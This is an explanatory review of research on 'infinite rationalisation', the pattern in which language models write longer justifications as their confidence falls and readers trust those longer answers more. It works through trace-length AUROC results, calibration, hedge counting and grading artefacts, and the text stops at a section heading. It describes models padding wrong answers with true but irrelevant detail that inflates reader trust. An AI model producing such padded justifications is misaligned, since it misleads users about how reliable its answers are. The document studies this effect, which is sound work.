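# Infinite rationalisation: AI explanations that lengthen as confidence falls, and the trust they win

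## What the pattern is and the terms needed to study it

Infinite rationalisation is a pattern in which a language model's justification for an answer gets longer as the model's confidence in the answer falls, and readers trust the answer more because of the extra length. When this happens, readers put more trust in answers that deserve less of it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

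Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which planet has the shortest day, and it correctly replies, "Jupiter, just under ten hours." The same person then asks which country has the most time zones. The chatbot answers Russia and adds four paragraphs on the distance from Kaliningrad to Kamchatka, the eleven zones in between, and the Soviet practice of running the country's trains on Moscow time. Those details are all true, but the answer is wrong, because France has twelve time zones thanks to its overseas territories. In this example, the model gave "Jupiter" a probability of 98% and "Russia" only 45%. The reader sees the short answer and the long one but not the probabilities, and could easily end up more confident about Russia.

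### Three claims in one

The example mixes three claims that researchers can test separately. The length claim is that text gets longer as the model's confidence falls. The trust claim is that longer text raises the reader's confidence. The combined claim is that both effects occur in the same answers, so people most trust the least reliable answers.

Researchers can test the length claim without human subjects. They collect a model's outputs and compare their lengths with the model's confidence, or with whether the answers were right, which is a related but separate question. *U-Space* (2026) makes the second comparison and reports that, on all four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the median length of the reasoning behind wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that behind right answers. But the lengths overlap too much for length alone to show whether a particular answer is wrong.

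Findings on how reasoning length relates to confidence differ. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence on every measure tried. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the estimated effect of length on confidence was near zero for most models and was positive in some models and negative in others. Suppressing certain word sequences made the reasoning considerably shorter, but average confidence stayed nearly the same across lengths. Both results can be true, because hard questions may lead to both long reasoning and low confidence without either causing the other.

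Testing whether longer explanations win trust requires an experiment with people that varies the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report such an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence.

Even if both of those claims hold, the combined claim does not follow, because correlations do not chain. Write $r_{ul}$ for the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the length of its text, and $r_{lt}$ for the correlation between length and reader trust. The correlation between uncertainty and trust can then lie anywhere in the range

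$$r_{ul}\,r_{lt} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{ul}^2)(1-r_{lt}^2)}.$$

With both correlations at 0.5, that range runs from −0.5 to 1. The two separate findings are therefore compatible with readers trusting uncertain answers a good deal more, or noticeably less. Readers might trust them less because an uncertain model may hedge as it rambles, and the hedging could reduce trust more than the rambling increases it. Only a study that measures uncertainty and trust on the same answers can show whether trust rises or falls with uncertainty.

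### Where the name comes from

"Infinite rationalisation" is not an established research term. The evidence comes from work under other names, none of which covers the whole pattern.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, coined "verbosity compensation" for the padded answers that models give even when told to be brief. "Trace length" is the amount of reasoning a model writes, which researchers use to gauge its confidence. The main example of this work is *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025). The "calibration gap" of Steyvers and colleagues is the difference between how reliable a model's own confidence is and how reliable people's confidence in the model is.

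"Overthinking" is the loosest of these labels, but *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines it strictly as anything a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. Overthinking is verbose if the extra text only wastes computation, and harmful if it leads the model to abandon the correct answer. Reducing verbose overthinking does not reduce the harmful kind. The chatbot that answered "Russia" never reached the correct answer, "France", so by this definition it did not overthink. Research that uses this definition therefore leaves out much of the pattern, namely long defences of answers that were wrong from the start.

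In psychology, "rationalisation" means finding respectable reasons for a conclusion that one reached some other way. When applied to a language model, the word describes text that offers reasons for an answer, which may or may not have produced that answer, and it implies no motive.

"Infinite" means that nothing in the text forces the justification to stop. A proof ends when it reaches the theorem, but the case for Russia can always continue with another fact about Siberia.

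### How a model writes, and what makes it stop

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. This set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. The surrounding software picks one token from it, often with some randomness, and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution from the longer text.

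Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose one token has a 97% probability of coming next and three others have 1% each. The entropy is about 0.24 bits, and the next token is nearly certain. If all four have 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, and each is equally likely to come next. Devic and colleagues call a token a "forking token" if the next-token entropy is high on average across all the places in a dataset where that token comes next. "Maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" are forking tokens in one of the reasoning models they examined.

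The model stops by the same mechanism. Its vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of the text, and the model finishes when the software picks that token. Nothing guarantees that this happens soon, so companies also impose outside limits, which don't depend on whether the argument has made progress. Developers who use Anthropic's Claude models can choose an effort level, which Anthropic's guide *Thinking* describes as soft guidance, and a maximum number of tokens, which is strict. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, a response that reaches its cap is returned with the status "incomplete", sometimes before the model has produced any visible text.

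Occasionally "infinite" is close to literal. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, repeating itself endlessly on two competition mathematics problems when the software always chose the most probable token. Once the final loop began, the probability of that token climbed towards 1, so entropy fell even as the model repeated itself. A model can therefore give its next token a probability close to 1 without having an answer.

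### The text a model works in and the text a user reads

Most of the evidence on length concerns reasoning traces, which users may never see. A reasoning trace is the working that developers train a reasoning model to write out before it answers. An explanation is the justification shown to the user beside the answer.

Commercial systems keep the two separate. OpenAI says its models' traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, but it does not release the raw text and provides a summary only to developers who request one. Anthropic never returns the raw trace either. A different model writes the summary, which the company's current models omit by default. A developer can therefore learn that a trace ran to 20,000 tokens without reading any of it, and may tell the user nothing about its length or contents.

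A model can also produce an explanation after it has chosen an answer. Steyvers and colleagues had the model answer first, then prompted it again to explain that answer. The search for an answer was already over, so it did not determine the length of the explanation. A finding that wrong answers have long traces therefore does not show that they have long explanations, nor does an experiment in which long explanations win trust show that long traces would. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the padding is in the reply itself, which the user sees.

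### Whose confidence

"Confidence" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the pattern depends on their coming apart.

Model confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, calculated from its token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one. For short free-form answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" relative to "false".

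Stated confidence is how confident a model says it is when asked, either as a number or in a phrase such as "highly likely". It is easy to collect but has quirks. For example, when Devic and colleagues let the model Skywork-OR1 give any whole number from 0 to 100, it gave only multiples of five, with 85 and 95 especially common.

Reader confidence is the probability a person assigns to the model's answer being correct. In a toy example by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's probability for its answer is 0.46, and the reader's is 0.95 after reading the explanation.

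Model confidence depends heavily on when it is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports that in vision-language models the probability of the answer tokens tends to rise after a reasoning trace, even when the answer is wrong. By then the trace has made the answer nearly explicit, so a high probability reflects how strongly the preceding text points to that answer more than it reflects knowledge of the world. In the invented example, "Russia" might score 45% straight after the question and 95% after four paragraphs about Russia. Researchers who used the second measurement could conclude that long justifications go with high confidence. That measurement captures something real, but the length claim is about confidence before the reasoning.

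### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match results. If a signal is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence turn out right. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

A system that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are right. Devic and colleagues compare it with a second system that is also right 70% of the time, but reports 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Anybody who noticed this rule could sort the second system's answers without a mistake, yet the system is poorly calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by their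 confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. The first system's error is zero. The second system's right answers have a gap of 0.4 and its wrong answers have a gap of 0.5, so its error is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43.

Calibration applies to length only after someone converts length into a probability, because a trace of 600 tokens doesn't by itself correspond to any particular chance of being right. Length can still rank answers, and the standard score for a ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

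Suppose a model gives six answers. The four right ones have lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 600 tokens, and the two wrong ones have lengths of 400 and 800. The signal is "shorter means more reliable". Four right answers and two wrong ones make eight pairs:

| | Right, 100 | Right, 200 | Right, 300 | Right, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, 400** | wrong is longer | wrong is longer | wrong is longer | right is longer |
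| **Wrong, 800** | wrong is longer | wrong is longer | wrong is longer | wrong is longer |

The wrong answer is longer in seven of the eight pairs, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so the score would be the same if the longest answer had run to 80,000 tokens instead of 800.

By the standards of this field, 0.875 is high, but no length cutoff cleanly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Flagging everything over 350 tokens catches both wrong answers but also flags the right answer at 600. Raising the cutoff to 700 avoids that error but misses the wrong answer at 400. The median wrong answer here is 2.4 times as long as the median right one, so typical lengths can differ greatly even when the lengths overlap as *U-Space* describes.

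AUROC also doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. If 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong and lengths are spread as in the example, the 350-token cutoff flags all 40 wrong answers and a quarter of the 960 right ones, or 240. Six out of seven flagged answers are then correct, so a reader who distrusted all of them would usually be wrong to do so.

Researchers need to set the direction of the signal before they compute the score. If greater length is instead taken to mean more reliable, the same six answers give 0.125. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, declared the direction of twelve signals in advance because reversing one by mistake turns a score of 0.72 into 0.28. The correct direction is not always obvious. In one model with 8 billion parameters, a high probability for the answer tokens pointed to correct answers with reasoning switched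 off and to wrong answers with it switched on.

The AUROC for reader confidence is calculated in the same way, from pairs of right and wrong answers that people have rated. If the combined claim is correct and people trust the less reliable answers more, their AUROC should be below 0.5, and they would do better by reversing their judgements. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants' average AUROC was somewhat above 0.5, but well below that of the model's own confidence.

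## How well the length of a reasoning trace predicts a wrong answer

Reasoning models usually write longer traces for the questions they get wrong. Devic and colleagues credit this observation to Alexandros Dimakis, who posted it on X in 2025 about DeepSeek-R1, a model whose full traces anyone can read. Ranking answers from shortest trace to longest generally gives an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8, about as good as asking the model how confident it is. The score depends heavily on the questions. It has reached 0.965 on one set of competition mathematics problems and fallen close to 0.5, the level of chance, on some multiple-choice tests.

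Some of the evidence is very thin. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 100 multiple-choice medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA collection. They found that answers with longer traces were more often wrong, and they suggest that a trace under 5,000 characters is a practical sign of a reliable answer and that the long traces may be attempts to rationalise wrong conclusions. But the model got only seven questions wrong, so everything they report about wrong answers rests on those seven cases, and one unusually long trace can distort the average. If six wrong answers had traces of 5,000 characters and the seventh had 26,000, the average would be 8,000.

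Devic and colleagues provide much firmer evidence on the same exam. They asked each of four models 1,000 MedQA questions, and each model got roughly 160 wrong. As a predictor of wrong answers, length scored between 0.734 and 0.823.

Ratios of typical lengths can also make the signal look stronger than it is. In *U-Space*, the median wrong trace was up to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, yet length averaged an AUROC of only 0.686 across the paper's three models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1). Overlapping lengths explain part of the difference, but the ratios also pool the three models. If the model that makes the most mistakes also writes the most, the pooled wrong traces will be longer even if length doesn't predict errors within any one model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the pooled lengths form two humps because the models differ in how much they usually write.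 The AUROC figures avoid this problem because the researchers calculated them for each model separately.

### Before and after reasoning training

Devic and colleagues asked whether the length of a reasoning trace helps predict wrong answers only after developers train a model to reason. They compared Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with six reasoning models built on it. Four have 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and two have 7 billion. Because all six started from Qwen2.5 models, their differences from Qwen2.5 mostly reflect the later training.

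Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which cover medicine, science, general knowledge and trivia. It did this once with each of three prompts, which asked for its confidence in different ways. One prompt offered ten phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", another asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and the third asked for the model's five best guesses with a confidence for each.

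Averaged over the ten datasets and three prompts, the AUROC scores are:

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5, 32B, before reasoning training** | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| **Qwen2.5, 7B, before reasoning training** | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
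| Nemotron | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3 | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

Before reasoning training, stated confidence predicts a wrong answer clearly better than length does. Afterwards the two predict about equally well, because length has improved more. On TriviaQA, the original 32B model wrote an average of 755 characters when it was right and 886 when it was wrong, while the reasoning-trained Skywork-OR1 wrote 2,666 and 4,601.

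Devic and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the signal is absent before reasoning training. When the prompt asked for five guesses, the length of the original 32B model's output scored 0.759 on TriviaQA and 0.693 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Asking for more writing was apparently enough to produce some of the signal.

The last column of the table combines the two signals without any training. The researchers rescale each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, so that tokens and percentages become comparable, and then add them with length counting against the answer. For an answer with stated confidence $c$ and trace length $\ell$, the score is

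$$s = \frac{c-\bar{c}}{\sigma_c} - \frac{\ell-\bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where the bars mark averages and the sigmas are standard deviations. This sum beat both of its ingredients in 110 of 120 cases for the 32B reasoning models (four models, ten datasets and three prompts).

This is probably partly because stated confidence produces many ties, such as Skywork-OR1's many 85s and 95s, and length can break them. In OpenThinker2's results, length helped predict correctness at any given level of stated confidence.

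One of the ten exceptions came from Folktexts, a dataset of questions about whether a person described in US census data earns more than a certain amount. Two people with the same age, education and job can have different incomes, so more reasoning can't settle the question. With the numerical prompt, Skywork-OR1's stated confidence scored 0.728 on this dataset, while its trace length scored only 0.564. Adding the two gave 0.691, worse than stated confidence alone.

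Length also has a practical advantage, since it can be measured without asking the model for it. In three of the 32B models, the average score for length changed by 0.005 or less when the prompt asked only for an answer and didn't mention confidence. So the extra text isn't just the model discussing how sure it is.

Trace length predicts wrong answers least well where the models are wrong most often, which is also where people most need a warning. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the four 32B models got only 39% to 46% right, and the AUROC of trace length was between 0.554 and 0.638. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of its trace length was 0.63 to 0.74 in the three models for which Devic and colleagues report it. Stated confidence became a worse predictor in much the same way.

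### How much of this is just difficulty

Hard questions take more steps and produce more mistakes, so trace length might predict wrong answers only because it reflects difficulty. Devic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 mathematics questions from DeepMath-103K, a dataset whose difficulty ratings combine several judgements from the language model GPT-4o. OpenThinker2 answered 86.3% of the questions correctly.

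Its correct traces also got longer as the questions got harder, so difficulty explains part of the pattern. But when the researchers compared only questions with the same difficulty rating, length still predicted errors better than chance, including at the hardest level. They also checked that the pattern doesn't depend on a known length bias in GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models.

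The difficulty control relies on ratings from GPT-4o, but questions that GPT-4o rates equally hard may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2. Any remaining difference in difficulty can produce both a longer trace and a wrong answer. Devic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest other measures, such as how long people take to solve each problem. Their result shows that length contains more information than one particular difficulty rating.

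### Open-ended mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi disputes the idea that reasoning training is what makes length informative. The study covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It counts Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice each, because both can answer with reasoning on or off. The other four are two Olmo 3 models that always reason and two Gemma 3 models that, according to Althoubi, have had no reasoning training.

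Each model attempted 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers across all models. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems that require the model to produce its own answer. GPQA-Diamond contains science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro contains questions on a range of subjects with ten options each.

On MATH-500, the length of the reasoning trace predicted wrong answers well for every model, with scores from 0.838 to 0.929. The reasoning models averaged 0.872, and the two models without reasoning training averaged 0.878. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, had the highest score. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative in the reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

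The Qwen3 pairs allow a closer comparison because switching reasoning on doesn't change the model's parameters. Across all five benchmarks, reasoning made the outputs about 4.5 times as long, but the AUROC for length on MATH-500 rose only from 0.838 to 0.868 in the smaller model and from 0.854 to 0.865 in the larger one. Lengthening every output doesn't improve the prediction unless it also changes how the outputs rank by length.

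These pairs can't show whether reasoning *training* is necessary, though, because Qwen3 has had that training whichever mode it is in. The case against Devic and colleagues therefore rests mainly on the two Gemma models, which come from a single family.

The format of the answer mattered much more. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics benchmarks, but only between 0.521 and 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones.

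Althoubi uses this difference to reconcile the two papers. Length can rank answers only if it varies, and on many tasks it barely does. A model without reasoning training may answer a trivia question in a few sentences whether or not it has the facts right. On competition mathematics, the same model's answers already vary widely in length, since it might solve an easy problem in three lines and fill pages with failed attempts at a hard one. Most of Devic and colleagues' datasets are more like the trivia questions, so length predicted errors poorly until reasoning training made the models write more. The TriviaQA figures fit this account, since the gap in length between right and wrong traces grew from 131 characters to nearly 2,000 with that training.

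Althoubi gives Devic and colleagues' range as 0.62 to 0.79 and says that it lies entirely within the range for multiple choice. The range of 0.62 to 0.79 is too narrow for individual datasets. Among the 32B reasoning models, length scored as high as 0.851 on TriviaQA, which is open-ended, and above 0.82 on MMLU and MedQA, which are multiple choice.

Accuracy seems to matter as well as format. The models got about 90% of MMLU and about 84% of MedQA right, but less than half of SuperGPQA. Accuracy isn't the only influence, though. On NonambigQA, a set of short open-ended questions, the models were right only 51% to 54% of the time, yet length still scored between 0.659 and 0.745, well above most of the SuperGPQA results. Neither paper varied the format while holding the questions and accuracy fixed, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

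### Lucky guesses

Multiple choice also limits how well any confidence signal can predict wrong answers, because some right answers are lucky guesses. A model is just as unsure when it guesses right as when it guesses wrong, so nothing in its output can distinguish the two.

Althoubi works out the limit by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing correctly. The share of questions to which the model knows the answer is then

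$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

A perfect signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but it can do no better than a coin toss between lucky and unlucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew. The second is half the share that it guessed.

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right after Althoubi excluded replies that didn't match any of the four options. Random guessing would get 25%. By this formula, the model answered only 18% of the questions without guessing, 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses, and no signal could score above 0.735.

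However, guessing explains little of the poor results on MMLU-Pro. Lucky guesses are rare with ten options, so the limit is at least 0.98 for all eight models, yet length never scored above 0.798. The rest of the shortfall must have another cause, such as how little the lengths vary or how weakly they correlate with mistakes.

### What happens on new benchmarks

Length predicted wrong answers less well when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks. Its AUROC fell for all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220, and for six of them it fell more than the AUROC of any other signal in the comparison. Althoubi concludes that length transfers to new material less well than the other signals.

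That may be true, but the comparison changes the question format as well as the material. Of the 671 problems in the other four benchmarks, 498 are multiple choice, and one would expect the change of format alone to cause a drop. The best score in the study, 0.965, came from AMC, which is one of the new benchmarks but is open-ended. A fairer test of transfer would leave out the multiple-choice questions and compare MATH-500 with AIME and AMC.

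### Counting hedges instead of tokens

Devic and colleagues found that counting expressions of doubt predicted wrong answers almost exactly as well as length did. They counted six words: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". With the two prompts for which they report the count, the two signals' averages were within 0.02 of each other in every 32B reasoning model. Some of these words are also forking tokens.

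Longer texts contain more of almost every word, including hedges. To test whether hedges help predict wrong answers once length is accounted for, Althoubi ranked answers by length and by number of hedges, predicted each answer's hedge rank from its length rank, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. An answer then counts as heavily hedged only if it has more hedges than others of its length.

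For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the hedge count alone scored 0.807 at predicting wrong answers on MATH-500. After Althoubi removed the effect of trace length, it scored 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, which indicates that the count had been a proxy for length.

Dividing the number of hedges by the length of the text reduced the score from 0.815 to 0.611, which is still above chance. For Gemma-3-12B, correcting for length reduced the score from 0.467 to 0.148, although an uninformative signal should score near 0.5. Either answers with unusually many hedges for their length were much more likely to be right, or the correction distorted the ranking. Hedge counts largely reflect length in Qwen3-8B, but that doesn't show that hedging is uninformative in every model.

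Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, use hedges in a way that depends less on length. They count both hedges and phrases that mark checking, such as "let me check" and "substitute back", and calculate

$$\text{hedge-to-verify ratio} = \frac{\text{hedges}}{\text{checks}+1}.$$

Suppose one trace has 6 hedges and 2 checks, and another, four times as long, has 24 hedges and 11 checks. The second looks far more doubtful if we count only hedges. But dividing the number of hedges by the number of checks plus one gives 2 for both, because the longer trace contains more checking as well as more doubt.

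Models use different words for hedging and checking, so the researchers compiled separate lists for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which traces led to right answers. They tested the ratio on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 21 combinations in all. Its average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.696 for length and 0.745 for stated confidence.

The averages hide large differences between models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, length was nearly useless for Qwen3-14B, scoring 0.524 against 0.746 for the ratio. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, length did better, scoring 0.827 against 0.645. Google provides only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and these contained few usable hedging and checking phrases to count.

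The ratio's advantage over length mostly disappears when each is combined with stated confidence. The ratio then scored 0.790 and length 0.775, a difference that was not statistically significant. All three benchmarks were multiple choice, where length tends to do worst, so the ratio might not beat length on open-ended mathematics.

A quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96% of these led to right answers, compared with about 80% of all answers. Length may explain some of this difference too. Each extra sentence is another place where a hedge could appear, so traces without hedges are likely to be short.

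For Claude, Grok and Gemini, Pandey and colleagues had only the summaries that the companies release, which are also what users can see. Summary length still scored 0.726 on average, so summarising doesn't necessarily destroy the signal. The length of full traces scored 0.674 on average, but those traces came from different models, so the two figures are hard to compare.

### Comparing questions and comparing attempts

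Almost all of this evidence compares answers to different questions. Devic and colleagues collected one answer per question with each prompt, so each pair behind their AUROC consists of a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. This comparison suits a hospital that wants to know which of a thousand answers a doctor should check. It doesn't help someone who asks one question twice, gets two different answers and wonders whether to believe the one with the shorter reasoning trace.

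The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. Every trace for the hard question is longer than every trace for the easy one. On each question, though, the right attempts are longer than the wrong ones, perhaps because the model checked its work on those attempts.

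The ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs of one right answer and one wrong. In 81 of them, a wrong answer to the hard question is longer than a right answer to the easy one. The rule "shorter is more reliable" fails in the other 19, so its AUROC is 0.81. Eighteen of those 19 pairs compare a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, so anyone who used the rule to choose between them would be wrong every time.

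Collecting several attempts per question doesn't solve the problem if researchers then pool them. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got 171 of its 4,000 MATH-500 answers wrong. Pairing each wrong answer with each of the 3,829 right ones gives about 655,000 pairs. At most 1,197 of these can involve two attempts at the same question, because each wrong answer can be paired with only seven other attempts at its question. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing about which attempt to prefer from an AUROC calculated on the whole pool.

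Evidence about attempts at the same question is scarcer and less consistent. In a 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1, Marjanović and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" for reasoning, where accuracy rises with the length of the trace up to a point and then falls. A very short attempt may have skipped a necessary step, while a very long one may have repeated itself. If this pattern holds, the best length even for a single question is somewhere in the middle, not the shortest.

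Althoubi's data allow a test of this, because each model attempted each problem eight times. If length helped identify the better attempts, giving shorter ones more weight in a vote should improve the result. Neither length nor any of the other signals produced a statistically significant improvement over a simple majority vote. But the test wasn't very sensitive, because weighting the votes changed the winning answer in only about 1.5% of cases.

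None of these comparisons shows that writing more causes mistakes. In an experiment in *U-Space*, researchers asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and replaced its reasoning with a count from 1 upwards. The model's preferred answer stayed the same even when the count ran to 20,000 tokens. Irrelevant text can therefore lengthen a trace without making the answer less reliable, but adding more reasoning may be different. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which accuracy fell when researchers forced models to continue past the point where they would normally stop.

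### Cut-off traces and biased grading

A limit on output length can by itself create a correlation between length and error. If a model reaches the limit before it gives an answer, a grader normally marks the attempt wrong. That attempt is also among the longest in the dataset, so length appears to predict an error that the limit caused.

The effect can be large on hard problems. Althoubi allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of any model's outputs hit that limit on MATH-500, but the reasoning models hit it in 8% to 11% of AIME attempts. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got 27.8% of its AIME attempts wrong, including 7.8% where it failed to give a usable answer, so more than a quarter of its "wrong answers" were missing answers.

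Devic and colleagues used a much lower limit of 4,096 tokens for their main results. They also ran two of the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens and a prompt that asked only for an answer. Length predicted wrong answers almost as well under the higher limit. Its average AUROC was 0.728 in OpenThinker2 and 0.693 in Skywork-OR1, compared with 0.735 and 0.720 for the same prompt under the lower limit. The runs with the higher limit also used more randomness in choosing tokens, so the limit isn't the only difference.

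*U-Space* deals with the problem more directly by excluding outputs that were cut off or had no readable answer. Length still scored 0.686, so missing answers can't be the whole explanation. But the exclusion also removes endless traces that never reach an answer, which are real failures that users may encounter. The choice depends on whether the aim is to predict any failure or only a wrong answer.

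Grading can produce a similar illusion. Some automatic graders score an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, and may mark down a correct reply because it is long. Length then appears to predict mistakes when it is predicting the grader's behaviour. Althoubi cites work by Santilli and colleagues (2025), which found that length was a competitive signal under word-overlap grading but the worst of the signals tested under a grader that ignored length.

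Althoubi avoids most of the problem by checking only whether the final number or letter matches, except when a reply doesn't contain one of the available options. Gemma-3-12B gave a calculated value instead of a letter in 7% of its GPQA-Diamond answers and 5% of its MMLU-Pro answers. Althoubi counted these replies as wrong, and at least on MMLU-Pro they were noticeably longer than the others. This makes length look like a somewhat better predictor of wrong answers on multiple choice than it is, so the true gap between the two formats may be wider than reported.

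Devic and colleagues graded answers with a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from which two of their 32B reasoning models were built directly. They asked for final answers that were as concise as possible, which should limit any bias against long replies. A language model can still make grading mistakes, so exact matching is safer where the question allows it.

### What a warning based on length is worth

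The value of a warning depends on how often the model makes mistakes as well as on AUROC. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A developer flags every answer whose trace exceeds a certain length, which catches 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |

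Flagged answers are nearly five times as likely to be wrong as the others. But three quarters of the flagged answers are right, and the flag misses 40 of the 100 mistakes. This is fairly typical of how well length predicts errors, since the flag alone would have an AUROC of 0.70, close to the averages for the 32B reasoning models.

The calculation is easier to adapt when expressed in odds. A wrong answer is three times as likely as a right one to get a flag (60% against 20%), so a flag triples the odds that an answer is wrong. Here the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, which is a 25% chance. The absence of a flag halves the odds, because 40% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones get no flag.

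If a model is wrong only 2% of the time, about 6% of the answers flagged at the same threshold would be wrong. For a model that is wrong half the time, 75% would be. The 75% is probably too high, because it assumes that the flag works equally well on harder material, and Devic and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't.

A length threshold doesn't carry over easily between benchmarks or models either. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B used an average of 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. A limit of 10,000 tokens might pick out unusually long traces on MATH-500 but flag a large share of those on AIME, even though the model gets 72% of AIME right. Gemma-3-27B averaged 771 tokens on MATH-500, so the same limit would flag almost nothing there.

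A developer who wants to turn length into a probability therefore needs graded answers from the same model on similar questions. Devic and colleagues mention isotonic regression as a principled method. Applied to trace length, it would estimate the chance of a right answer at each length, with the constraint that the estimate never rises as traces get longer. The 5,000-character threshold that Moëll and colleagues suggest would also need checking against graded answers before anyone used it with another model or exam.

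## How uncertainty turns into extra words

If uncertainty makes a model's answers longer, it must change which tokens the software picks before the end marker. Zhang and colleagues propose a simple way this could start with the first token.

### When no answer stands out

In one example, a model was told to answer questions about research papers as concisely as possible. When asked for the number of people in a measurement of user satisfaction, it correctly replied "34,432". It answered another question, about the average length of some sentences, with "Average sentence length: 16.5 words", but the right answer was 15.5.

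In the next-token distribution for the first question, one informative token stood out. The distribution for the second question was flatter and no number stood out, so the reply opened with "Average", which didn't commit it to any number. The sentence then had to continue, because a reply can't end with "Average".

Here is an invented example of how this could work. Suppose a model gives the right number a probability of 90% and "Average" 10%. The entropy is 0.47 bits, and the number is the most probable token. Now suppose the model can't tell which of fifteen numbers is right and gives each of them 6%, with "Average" still at 10%. The entropy rises to about 4 bits, and "Average" becomes the most probable token.

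If the software always takes the most probable token, the reply switches from a bare number to a sentence. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, "Average" still comes up only one time in ten, so flattening alone would add no words. For replies to lengthen in that case, the model would also have to give safe openings more probability when it is unsure. That is plausible, because a safe opening fits whichever number turns out to be right, but Zhang and colleagues support the mechanism only with a few example distributions.

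The safe opening also just postpones the choice, because the model still has to produce a number after "Average sentence length:". This mechanism explains only a few extra words. Explaining four paragraphs on Russian time zones would require a mechanism that keeps operating after the first sentence.

### Verbosity compensation in short answers

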